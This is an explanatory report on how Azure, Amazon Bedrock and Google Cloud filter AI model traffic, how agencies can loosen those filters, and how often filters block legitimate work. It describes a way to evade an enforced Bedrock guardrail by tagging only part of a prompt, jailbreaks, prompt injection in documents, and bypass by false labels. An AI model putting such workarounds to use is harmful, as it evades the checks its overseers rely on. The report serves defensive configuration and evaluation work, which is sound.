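Relying on each developer to specify a guardrail is risky for a large agency, so Amazon lets administrators impose one. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a preview description from January, explains how. An administrator creates a guardrail in the agency's management account, which controls its other AWS accounts, and saves a numbered version that those accounts can't edit. The administrator then gives the other accounts permission to use it, names it in a policy, and attaches that policy to the whole agency, a department or a single account.

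From then on, the guardrail applies to model calls from those accounts even if the application doesn't name one. Administrators can also enforce a guardrail within a single account. On April 3, 2026, AWS extended organization-wide enforcement to all commercial and GovCloud regions where guardrails are supported (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026).

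If several guardrails apply to the same call, Bedrock enforces all of them, so the strictest setting applies. Suppose a department sets the violence filter to Medium for everyone, and its intelligence office sets its own guardrail to Low. The department's setting would still block a report classed as violent with MEDIUM confidence. The office would need the department to loosen the shared guardrail or exempt the office's account. On Azure, by contrast, a developer can replace the deployment's guardrail with a looser one for a single request.

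Developers may still be able to get around an enforced guardrail by tagging part of a prompt as the user's input, because the guardrail then checks only that part. Tagging is useful when the rest of the prompt consists of lengthy standing instructions, but a developer could also tag a harmless sentence and leave the rest unchecked. Administrators can prevent this by setting "input_tags" to "ignore". The sample policy in AWS's instructions sets it to "honor", so an administrator who copies the policy unchanged still allows the workaround.

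Enforcement can also stop legitimate work. A model that doesn't support guardrails returns an error when an administrator enforces one, which could break an agency's document search if it uses embedding models. AWS warns that if the guardrail identifier in the organization's policy is mistyped, every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fails. AWS doesn't explain what happens to calls sent through bedrock-mantle, where guardrails don't work. An administrator who wants complete coverage should test that route or block access to it.

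### Google's settings for Gemini

Google Cloud's adjustable filters for Gemini cover four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They have no separate category for violence. Dangerous content means content that "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities", which would include instructions for making a bomb but not a summary of a bombing.

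These filters check only the model's answers, according to an undated Google Cloud overview. The analyst can therefore paste in the bombing report without triggering them, but they could block the summary. If they do, the application receives an empty answer with the reason "SAFETY".

The customer chooses a setting for each category. The table gives the options as of July 2026.

| Setting | What the filter blocks | Does the application receive scores? |
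| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Answers scored low, medium or high | Yes |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Answers scored medium or high | Yes |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Answers scored high | Yes |
| BLOCK_NONE | Nothing | Yes |
| OFF | Nothing | No |

Google calculates a probability score and a severity score for each category. When an application calls Gemini directly, the filter by default uses both scores and blocks an answer if either reaches the threshold. Developers can switch to a method that uses only probability, which is the only method available in Google's web console. An answer with low probability and high severity could therefore pass when an administrator tests a setting in the console but be blocked in the finished application, even though the threshold looks the same.

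BLOCK_NONE and OFF both let every answer through these filters, but only BLOCK_NONE returns the scores, much like annotate mode on Azure. Any customer can choose OFF, but BLOCK_NONE isn't available to all users for generally released models, so an agency may need Google's permission to monitor harmful answers without blocking them. An agency without that permission could choose BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH and collect the scores, though the filter would still block some answers.

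OFF has been the default filter setting since Gemini 2.5 Flash. One code sample in Google's July 2026 documentation still labels BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default, probably left over from an earlier version. Google's separate service for developers also defaulted to OFF in October 2026, which Google explained by citing "the model's inherent safety". In other words, Google expects refusal training to prevent most harmful responses.

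Google's overview acknowledges a weakness in that explanation. Determined attackers may still jailbreak a model in its default configuration, while the adjustable filters are "robust against jailbreaks" because they work independently of the model. A customer who keeps the default settings therefore gives up the layer that would still work after a successful jailbreak. This matters less for an agency whose users are all vetted employees than for a public website, though instructions hidden in a document could also manipulate the model.

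To check prompts, Google's customers can turn on a free jailbreak classifier, which is off by default. Google also sells Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers for jailbreaks, harmful content, sensitive data and malware. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes "floor settings" that apply this screening across a project, much as Amazon's enforcement does across an account. Google Cloud also suggests having a second Gemini model judge whether a prompt is safe, or using its data loss protection (DLP) service to mask sensitive information before the prompt reaches Gemini.

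Customers cannot turn off some of Google's protections. Google blocks child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and it has a separate filter against reproducing copyrighted text. The personal information filter could affect government work, for example if a personnel office asks Gemini to extract identity numbers from scanned forms. Google's documentation describes the settings for ordinary cloud customers, and its agreement with the Pentagon may include different ones.

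Unlike Amazon, Google doesn't change the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, although a later version may come with new ones. An agency that has tested its settings on one version of Gemini can expect these filters to behave the same way until it switches to another.

### The three platforms side by side

The table compares Azure's filters for OpenAI models with Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's filters for Gemini. The Azure entries are based on Microsoft's statements from December 2025 to June 2026. The Amazon and Google entries are based mainly on documentation from April to November 2026, along with the undated pages described above.

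| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On by default? | Yes, at the medium threshold | No | No, since Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What do the harm filters check? | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Answers only |
| What do they measure? | Severity | Confidence | Probability, or probability and severity together |
| Who can switch them off? | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Any customer, unless an administrator enforces a guardrail | Any customer |
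| Who can get labels or scores without blocking? | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Any customer | Customers to whom Google grants access |
| What stays fixed? | Some threshold for each of the four harms, unless Microsoft approves its removal | Blocking of apparent child sexual abuse images; child safety and privacy controls on Nova models | Blocking of child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information; the copyright filter |

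A report that an agency uses a model on Azure "with the filters off" therefore implies that the agency applied to turn them off and Microsoft agreed. On Google Cloud, the same report may only mean that nobody changed the default.

The platforms differ much less for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft wrote in December 2025 that it had no built-in filter for Claude, and Bedrock applies one only if the customer or an administrator adds a guardrail. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images sent to Claude but doesn't check Claude's answers. Google says this classifier is separate from the filters Anthropic supplies with its models. On all three platforms, an agency that sends Claude a written question about explosives therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's safeguards, unless it has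 added its own filter.

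## How does a government customer get a filter weakened or switched off?

An agency that only needs to get the bombing report past Azure's filter can raise the violence threshold itself. But suppose its counterterrorism office also reads captured propaganda and writes profiles of militant commanders. The classifiers would probably rate this material as high severity, so the office decides to apply for modified content filters.

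### Who can apply to Microsoft

In June 2026, Microsoft said that customers who had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible program also had to meet "additional requirements". It didn't list the requirements or name the programs.

A customer can't tell from its Azure contract whether Microsoft considers it managed. A Microsoft employee explained in 2023 that managed customers are those on Microsoft's "Managed Account List". The employee was replying to Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, whose financial technology company had received a refusal marked "UNMANAGED CUSTOMER". The employee believed Microsoft restricted the option to modify filters because doing so increases the risk of misuse.

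Unmanaged customers have no clear way to become managed customers. In June 2025, a Microsoft moderator told 坂井 (2025), in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, to ask the sales team about becoming one. In July, however, Microsoft said it couldn't accept such requests. It invited unmanaged customers to submit the filter form anyway and said it would contact them about any opportunity to join an eligibility program.

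A customer may not learn of the rule until late in a project. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a start-up that had spent a year building a product for sensitive data. It had already loosened its filters as far as it could without approval, but they still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless. Microsoft refused the start-up's application in May 2026 and gave "Unmanaged" as the reason.

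A defense department probably has a Microsoft account team, but a small agency that buys Azure through a contractor may not. Microsoft's eligibility rules don't exempt government customers, so such an agency should find out whether it qualifies before it builds anything that depends on approval.

### Registering what the model is for

Microsoft used to limit what all its customers could do with OpenAI's models, whatever their filter settings. Under the older rules in Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use the models only for purposes they had declared. Microsoft vetted each customer before granting access at its "sole discretion".

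In July 2025 Microsoft listed Azure OpenAI as a service that required registration. By June 2026 commercial customers had to register only to use certain restricted models or to modify their filters or abuse monitoring.

Government customers may still face the older rule. Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, as of November 2025, required agencies to register all their uses and permitted only those listed on the form. It listed ineligibility and applying from a personal email address as possible reasons for denial. The form covers access to the models, so agencies must still apply separately to change their filters. Microsoft may have relaxed the registration requirement since then, as it did for commercial customers.

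Customers applying for modified filters also choose a purpose from a list. Microsoft said in July 2025 that customers could use a restricted feature only for the purpose they had selected when registering. An approval for the work of an agency's counterterrorism office therefore wouldn't automatically cover its personnel office, even if both used the same Azure account. Customers could use a feedback form to suggest a purpose that wasn't on the list.

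### The Azure Government form

Azure Government has its own form for requesting modified content filters. In October 2024, a Microsoft moderator directed government customers to the form in the post *How to Disable Content Filter in Azure OpenAI Resource* (ManoharLakkoju, 2024). Microsoft also linked to the form from its main Azure Government page in July 2025.

By April 2026, the page mainly listed models and no longer had that link. But in June 2026, nearly the same notice was on another Microsoft page, about Azure Government deployment types. Agencies that needed modified filters still had to apply, and Microsoft still made them partly responsible for detecting misuse.

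The form covers only the filters. An agency that also wants to change abuse monitoring has to apply separately, and Microsoft warned in June 2026 that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning it off.

In November 2025, a Microsoft moderator advised van Halen, who ran a service for investigating crimes and cold cases, on what to write in an application (van Halen, 2025, *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access*). The moderator recommended explaining the public interest in the work, what the datasets contain, why the service needs to handle them factually, and which internal controls apply. The counterterrorism office could follow this advice by describing who reads the propaganda, who reviews the model's summaries and how long it keeps the records. But this was informal advice to a commercial customer, and an application that follows it could still fail.

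### Microsoft's decision

Microsoft said in July 2025 that applicants would hear back within 5 to 10 business days, though some reviews could take longer. 坂井 applied on May 14, 2025, to modify abuse monitoring and had received no decision by June 3. An agency with a fixed launch date should allow more than two weeks.

Refusals don't always come with an explanation. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) reported a refusal in January 2025 without mentioning a reason. A volunteer moderator guessed that Microsoft's responsible AI policies were the reason and suggested applying again with more detail. The refusal that Bell received had a field labeled "Application Denial Reason (Optional)", which suggests that reviewers can leave it blank.

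An applicant can try again after a refusal. A copy of a later Microsoft FAQ, stored on another website in April 2026, tells applicants to address the reasons for the denial and then resubmit. An applicant who never received a reason would have to guess what to change. The FAQ also suggests that applicants add information about their use and talk to their account team. It doesn't describe an appeal or a review by anyone outside the approval process.

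Microsoft's public pages on restricted access don't explain how reviewers weigh an intelligence agency's needs against the risk of misuse. They also don't state how many applications come from agencies or what share of those Microsoft approves. The forum posts don't provide this information either, because none of these applicants identified themselves as a government agency and customers who get approval have little reason to post.

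### From approval to a changed deployment

Approval allows the agency to change its filters, but they stay on until someone changes them. According to the April 2026 copy of the FAQ, Microsoft confirms the approval by email and makes the approved options available in the customer's Azure subscription.

An administrator can then give the counterterrorism office its own deployment with the violence filter off, while everyone else in the agency keeps the default. The administrator can also reverse this. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, which describes an earlier version of Foundry, says customers can change or remove a deployment's filters at any time.

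In May 2026, Microsoft listed content filters as supported in Azure Government and fine-tuning as unsupported. So an agency couldn't then fine-tune a model there on its own examples to make it refuse less often.

An agent's filters need a separate check because its guardrail replaces the one on its model. An agency that turns its chat tool into an agent could accidentally bring back the violence filter it had switched off. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (September 9, 2026) announced that the company's agent service and three GPT-5.6 models had become available in Azure Government, but it didn't mention filters.

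Microsoft's moderators have disagreed about how much of the content filtering an approved customer can turn off. One of them, ManoharLakkoju, wrote in 2024 that approved customers have "complete control" over it. The moderator who answered van Halen a year later listed protections that nobody can disable, including those against sexual content involving minors and "explicit acts of violence". If the later answer were right, the filter might still block the most violent material for approved customers.

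Microsoft's June 2026 rule on approval allows guardrails to be fully off. That supports the 2024 answer, at least on violence, and the rule should carry more weight than a forum reply. The agency can settle the question for its own work by running a few of its most graphic documents through the changed deployment.

### Microsoft's written rules after the filter is off

Microsoft's code of conduct, the usage policy for its AI services, still applies when the filter is off. In the April 2025 version, Microsoft applied its content rules to everything a customer sends or receives "regardless of content filter settings". The rules prohibit graphic violence and any content that "depicts an act of terrorism".

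Read literally, this bans the bombing report, so an agency with Microsoft's permission to switch off the violence filter could still break the code by summarizing the report. Microsoft presumably doesn't intend this, since that would make its permission useless for counterterrorism work. But the code's exception for otherwise prohibited content covers only testing and improving safety systems, not intelligence analysis. The agency therefore needs contract terms or a written statement from Microsoft that covers its documents as well as its filter settings.

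Approval also loosens one of the written rules. The code bans customers from identifying people by their faces, voices or other physical characteristics, "except to the extent" that Microsoft has approved them for modified filtering or abuse monitoring. An approved agency might therefore be allowed to use a model to identify someone in a photograph. Other bans have no such exception, including the one on facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States.

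Customers must also put "strong technical controls" on their applications' inputs and outputs. The code doesn't require these controls to be Microsoft's filters. The counterterrorism office could meet the requirement by restricting the unfiltered deployment to named analysts and having a supervisor review samples of its output. Microsoft can, at its sole discretion, cut off access to the service for customers who break the code.

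### Amazon's route

An agency on Amazon Bedrock can weaken or remove its own guardrails without asking AWS. It needs AWS's approval only to adjust the moderation built into Amazon's Nova models.

Even without a guardrail, the agency may get refusals. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, an undated post for public-sector customers, attributes refusals and blocks to the developer's training of the model, the developer's usage policy, and Bedrock's own abuse detection. The post says these safeguards can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of a police analyst who reviews threatening messages.

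AWS advises agencies to check the developer's usage policy before they start building. Policies differ on law enforcement, surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing and automated decisions about people. AWS says that some restrictions "are absolute" and that developers may grant exceptions to others, but it doesn't say which are which. The agency's lawyers have to work that out from each developer's terms.

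If the policy allows the work, the agency can test the model with its own documents. AWS suggests measuring how often the model completes the task, which kinds of content it refuses, how good its answers are, and whether small changes in wording affect the result. The counterterrorism office could give the same hundred reports to several models and compare the results. AWS recommends repeating the tests periodically, because refusals can change between model versions.

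Bedrock offers models from many developers, so an agency that gets too many refusals can switch to another model, which may be faster than negotiating an exception. But an agency that has to stay in GovCloud has fewer models to choose from, and a model that refuses less often may also write worse summaries.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

An agency that wants to keep using Claude may have to negotiate with Anthropic, even if it pays AWS or Microsoft for the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach Claude "through cloud providers and authorized resellers", so an agency with the cloud company's permission to change a filter must still follow that policy.

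Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 16, 2026) sets out how a government can get different terms. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Even if an agency has the legal authority to do something, Anthropic makes an exception only if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit the potential harm.

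Anthropic's example is foreign intelligence analysis, which it may allow for "carefully selected government entities" in accordance with the law. In an earlier announcement, it said this includes combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activity. The counterterrorism office might qualify if it studies foreign groups. A police department investigating people in its own country would need a different exception.

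Such an exception changes only the contract. The agency may use Claude for intelligence analysis without breaking the policy, but Claude may still decline some requests because of its refusal training, and Anthropic's classifiers may still block others. Anthropic would also have to adjust its classifiers or supply a different model, as it has done with Claude Gov, its line of models for national security customers. An agency negotiating an exception should ask about the classifiers and the model too, or its staff may get permission to do work that the model still refuses. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon also concerned how far the company would tailor its terms.

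### Access programs with relaxed safeguards

Developers also run programs that relax their own classifiers for approved users. These programs mostly cover cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge can help both defenders and attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for a known flaw in Windows. A security team could use this ability to judge how urgently to fix a flaw, and an attacker could use it to break in.

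Anthropic offers the same model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" with the safeguards lifted in some areas. It first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

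Version 5.1 kept this arrangement. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a personal blog post from release day, describes the two models as identical except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. People and organizations whose work the restrictions affect could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same split for the next version, with access for "a set of vetted organizations".

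Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the Cyber Verification Program already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, and that Anthropic planned to add access to Mythos-class models later.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a consulting firm's analysis, lists the US government among those with access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with Glasswing partners and approved biology researchers. But not every agency necessarily qualifies. A city's security team, for example, might have to apply for verification like any other organization.

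Anthropic also keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety, which some agencies may not be able to accept. It is preparing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on text stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is available, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

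OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with advanced cyber abilities. Axios reported in June 2026 that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it planned to expand access through its Daybreak program and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

These programs relax safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, not for descriptions of violence, so they would not help the analyst with the bombing report. They matter more to the team that protects the agency's networks, which could be using Mythos with reduced safeguards while the counterterrorism office is still waiting for Microsoft to decide on its violence filter.

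### The routes compared

The table brings these routes together with the settings that agencies can change themselves.

| Route | Who applies | Who decides | What changes | What stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher threshold on Azure | Nobody; an administrator changes the setting | The agency | The filter lets medium-severity text through | Blocking of high-severity text; refusal training; Microsoft's code of conduct |
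| Modified content filters on Azure | A managed customer or a member of an eligible program; Azure Government has its own form | Microsoft | The agency can turn the harm filters off or use annotate mode | Refusal training; most of Microsoft's code of conduct; abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft also approves a change to it |
| Weaker guardrail on Bedrock | Nobody; an administrator changes the setting | The agency | The content filters block less or nothing | Refusal training; the developer's usage policy; AWS's abuse detection |
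| Adjusted moderation on Amazon Nova | A customer with a business use, through its AWS account manager | AWS | Nova answers more requests in the approved areas | Protections for children and privacy |
| Gemini's adjustable filters set to OFF | Nobody; an administrator or developer changes the setting | The agency | The filters stop blocking answers | Refusal training; Google's fixed protections |
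| Exception to Anthropic's usage policy | A government customer, through its contract | Anthropic | The agency may use Claude for work that the policy otherwise prohibits | Refusal training and Anthropic's classifiers, unless Anthropic changes them separately |
| Anthropic's verification programs | People and organizations working in cybersecurity or life sciences | Anthropic | Anthropic relaxes its safeguards in that field | The underlying model; 30-day data retention by default for Mythos |
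| OpenAI's access for cyber work | Security researchers, government partners and corporate partners | OpenAI | Approved users get cyber abilities that OpenAI restricts for others | Axios doesn't specify |

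## How often do filters block legitimate government work?

Before an agency applies for any of these changes, it should find out how much of its work the filter blocks. No platform or agency appears to have published that figure. The public evidence consists of customer complaints and tests on other kinds of text. Simple arithmetic also shows why most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even if the filter is quite accurate.

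### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when a filter blocks acceptable content. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it lets harmful content through.

Many false positives come from words that sound worse than they are. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about "killing", or ending, a computer process. Others are harder to explain. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer says Azure blocked an instruction in French to ask users whether they preferred formal or informal address. The error message labeled the text "Sexual (medium)".

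Jailbreak checks can also block legitimate requests. In *LiveKit Support for Transcript Normalization Before LLM Calls*, a voice application developer reports that Azure's jailbreak check blocked callers who spelled their names letter by letter. All four harm classifiers had rated the text safe, so raising the violence threshold wouldn't have helped. A public agency's phone line could easily have the same problem.

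The harmful text that filters miss often has no obvious warning signs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and OLMo-2-7B, a small model that raised few false alarms, passed it as acceptable. A filter that raises few false alarms may also be missing a lot of harmful text.

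### Why most blocks can be wrong

In this invented example, an agency's staff send 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 99,900.

The filter therefore blocks 90 harmful prompts and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its 2,088 blocks are correct. It also misses 10 harmful prompts.

The share of blocks that are correct is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

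The result is so low because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to block no more than about 0.09% of harmless prompts. On a public website where 1% of prompts are harmful, about 31% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. So the same filter's blocks can be less reliable in an office of vetted employees than on a public website.

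If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts, an employee who sends 20 of them a day would get about two wrong blocks in a five-day week. The rate would be higher for tasks that pass through several checks, as an agent's often do. If each check has the same 2% error rate and the errors are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block.

A rate of 2% is plausible. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a research filter and reports that versions of the filter blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real-world traffic. These are the developers' own figures, and the platforms' filters may do better or worse. At 3.7%, the invented agency would have about 3,700 wrong blocks a day.

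Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The table continues the invented example with three settings of the same filter.

| Setting | Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 99,900) | Share of blocks that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 97 | 7,992 | 1% |
| Middle | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Lenient | 60 | 300 | 17% |

Moving from the middle setting to the lenient one prevents about 1,700 wrong blocks a day but lets 30 more harmful prompts through. An agency might accept that if the extra prompts were only rude messages, but not if they could lead to serious harm, such as requests for help with a weapon.

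Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, where they tested several filters, including Azure's and Amazon's. Stronger security often made the filters less usable. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filter was in the comparison. Reducing both missed harmful content and wrongly blocked requests requires a more accurate classifier.

### When the classifier is right about the text

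The analyst's bombing report is a different problem. It does describe violence, so rating it as violent is correct. The block still stops lawful work because the classifier rates the text without reliable information about who is reading it or why. AWS's warning about police analysts who review threats concerns the same problem.

In another invented example, the counterterrorism office sends 1,000 prompts a day, all for lawful work, and 600 of them contain material violent enough to reach the filter's threshold. With the same error rates as before, the filter blocks 540 of those 600 prompts and 8 of the other 400. It classifies the text correctly in 540 of its 548 blocks, or nearly 99%, but none of the blocks prevents any misuse.

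A more accurate classifier would block more legitimate work. If it caught 99% of violent text instead of 90%, it would block 594 of the 600 prompts instead of 540.

The remedy therefore depends on why the filter blocked the text. If it wrongly flagged a harmless text, the agency can report the error to the platform, though this may not lead to a better classifier. An agency whose text was correctly classified as violent needs a different setting or a different filter.

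Both problems can occur in the same application. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, describes a tool for transcribing and documenting psychiatric sessions. Azure blocked the phrase "no self-injury intentions", which means the patient does not intend self-harm. It also blocked "patient reports past suicidal ideation", which is about self-harm but belongs in a medical record.

A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter is intentionally conservative about self-harm and that this leads to false positives. The moderator suggested labeling each note at the start as a psychiatric note from an authenticated clinician, but warned that this might not work. An agency could label its intelligence reports in the same way. However, if a filter became more lenient whenever a text was labeled official, people could easily bypass it with false labels.

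### What tests have found

Tests of the cloud platforms' filters give very different results, largely because they use different material:

- Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, collected 68 published conversations in which a chatbot had behaved badly. They then made a harmless version of each by rewriting the chatbot's answers.
- Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, generated more than 100,000 harmful and harmless examples based on written policies from eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity.
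- *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) used harmless examples that reviewers had selected from mostly harmful datasets because they were hard to judge.
- Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by a consulting firm, compared three cloud providers' filters with several other products.

| Test | Filter | Harmful material caught | Harmless material wrongly flagged |
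| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Azure, with its jailbreak check | 33 of 68 conversations (49%) | 1 of 68 conversations (1.5%) |
| Kang and colleagues | Azure | 0% to 13%, depending on the field | See below |
| Kang and colleagues | Amazon Bedrock | 27% to 80%, depending on the field | See below |
| *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* | Amazon | See below | 10.2% of ambiguous examples |
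| Wavestone | Azure | See below | None |

Azure's detection rates were low partly because its four harm classifiers aren't designed to catch insider trading or forged legal documents. They also don't cover false information, which was involved in more than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed. The results therefore don't show that Azure would miss violent text. Bedrock's higher rates in the same test may be due to its Misconduct category.

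The single false positive for Azure in *RealHarm* is less reassuring than it looks. With only 68 harmless conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. For filters like Azure's that don't process whole conversations, the researchers checked only the chatbot's answers in the harmless versions, and they had just rewritten those answers to be harmless. The result thus indicates little about violent documents in prompts. The researchers themselves warn against treating their small dataset as a quantitative benchmark. (Their table lists a false positive rate of 2.94% for Azure because it divides the one error by the 34 conversations that Azure flagged, not by the 68 harmless ones.)

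*POLY-GUARD* reports its main results as F1 scores, not false positive rates. An F1 score combines the share of harmful content that a filter catches with the share of flagged content that is actually harmful. If half of the cybersecurity examples were harmless, Bedrock's scores would imply that it wrongly flagged about one in five of the harmless ones. This estimate is rough, and the harmless examples were difficult because the researchers made them by rewriting harmful examples on the same topics.

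Wavestone also used F1 scores, and all three cloud providers scored above 80%. But Azure did relatively poorly on both main measures in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, which warns that its ambiguous examples produce many more false positives than ordinary harmless text would. *PGuard* reports a similar gap for a single filter, whose versions wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of queries in two collections designed to test for excessive blocking, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of real-world text queries.

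Little can be concluded from one test of a filter. Wavestone found that LLM Guard, an open-source filter, classed every prompt as harmless, but *RealHarm* reports that it flagged 35 of 68 harmless conversations. The testers may have configured it differently. Published results for Azure or Bedrock likewise may not apply to an agency that configures its filters differently.

There is less evidence about Google. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, includes Model Armor, Google's separate screening product, but not Gemini's adjustable filters. It also converts each product's output to a scale from 0 to 1. A severity of 4 out of 7 on Azure becomes 0.572, while OpenAI's moderation service supplies a confidence score. The comparison therefore mixes severity ratings with confidence scores, which measure different things.

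*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend for errors on hate speech. These services are not the filters that Microsoft, Google and Amazon place around hosted models.

None of this evidence closely resembles an intelligence analyst's workload. *POLY-GUARD* doesn't cover military or intelligence work, and the *RealHarm* conversations come from published chatbot incidents. An agency that wants to know how often filters block its own legitimate work has to measure the rate itself.

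### Cases from public services

There are few public accounts of filters blocking government work. None of the people whose complaints are described here said they worked for a police force, a military unit or another agency.

The closest case comes from a supplier. *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content* (B.B, January 2026) describes a tool that summarizes meetings between citizens and support workers in employment programs, rehabilitation and victim support. Azure's filter could block a summary when participants discussed abuse, assault or self-harm, which are often the reason for such a meeting. B.B said the blocks broke "critical workflows" but gave no numbers.

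B.B had already set the thresholds to "the lowest available level", which on Azure could mean either the most lenient setting or the strictest. If it was the strictest, B.B could have removed many of the blocks without Microsoft's approval. A Microsoft moderator advised B.B to check the setting but didn't explain which end of the scale was lenient.

The same confusion may affect other complaints. In February 2026, an Azure customer called JDA reported that the violence filter was blocking an agent built on professional data. A Microsoft moderator called this "expected behavior" even with the violence category "set to LOW", which could again mean either the strictest or the most lenient setting.

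Two of the customers who sought modified filters, van Halen and Bell, had related problems. Van Halen, whose case is probably the closest of these to police work, wanted to work with sensitive investigative material, including the public Epstein documents. The filter blocked an apparently harmless prompt of Bell's, even after every passage that anyone might misread was removed. Bell also expected other prompts to contain sensitive discussions as a normal part of the work, so a more accurate classifier would have fixed only the mistaken blocks.

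Some complaints about filters are probably about refusals by the model. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) describes setting the violence and self-harm filters to their most lenient level and still getting an apology when asking for help with medical appointment bookings. A polite sentence like that usually comes from the model rather than the filter.

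Police forces use models on Azure to write about crime. Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024) describes Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports. It claims that time spent on reports fell by 82%, although its headline gives the decrease as half. These vendor figures don't show how often the filter blocked a report about an assault, or which settings Axon used.

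### Alternatives to switching the filter off

An agency can limit a looser setting to the people and tasks that need it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, an administrator can let a selected group of users turn off harmful content protection for one conversation. The protection comes back on when the user starts a new one. In an undated guide for administrators, Microsoft suggests the feature for investigations, law enforcement, legal review and social work, which indicates that the company recognizes that filters can block legitimate work.

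The analyst could use this switch for the bombing report and keep the filter on for everything else. Protections against prompt injection, copyright violations and biological threats stay on even when the switch is used. The switch affects only text, not images. Microsoft's guide for administrators says the default filters stay on for agents, but its undated guide for users says the switch works in Microsoft agents too. As of October 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed the feature only for its worldwide commercial cloud, so agencies in a government cloud may not have had it.

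Agencies that build their own applications can give a cleared team a separate deployment. In the invented example, the counterterrorism office sends 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 daily prompts. If the agency turned off the violence filter only for that office, the filter would still cover the other 99,000. Turning off all the filters for everyone would lose the 90 correct blocks a day to solve a problem that mainly affects 1% of the traffic. With a separate deployment, the agency would have to keep the access list up to date, and the violence filter would not block a member of the cleared team who misused the model.

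Annotate mode is most useful for finding out how often filters would block legitimate work while that work continues, but it lets harmful content through, and on Azure it needs Microsoft's approval.

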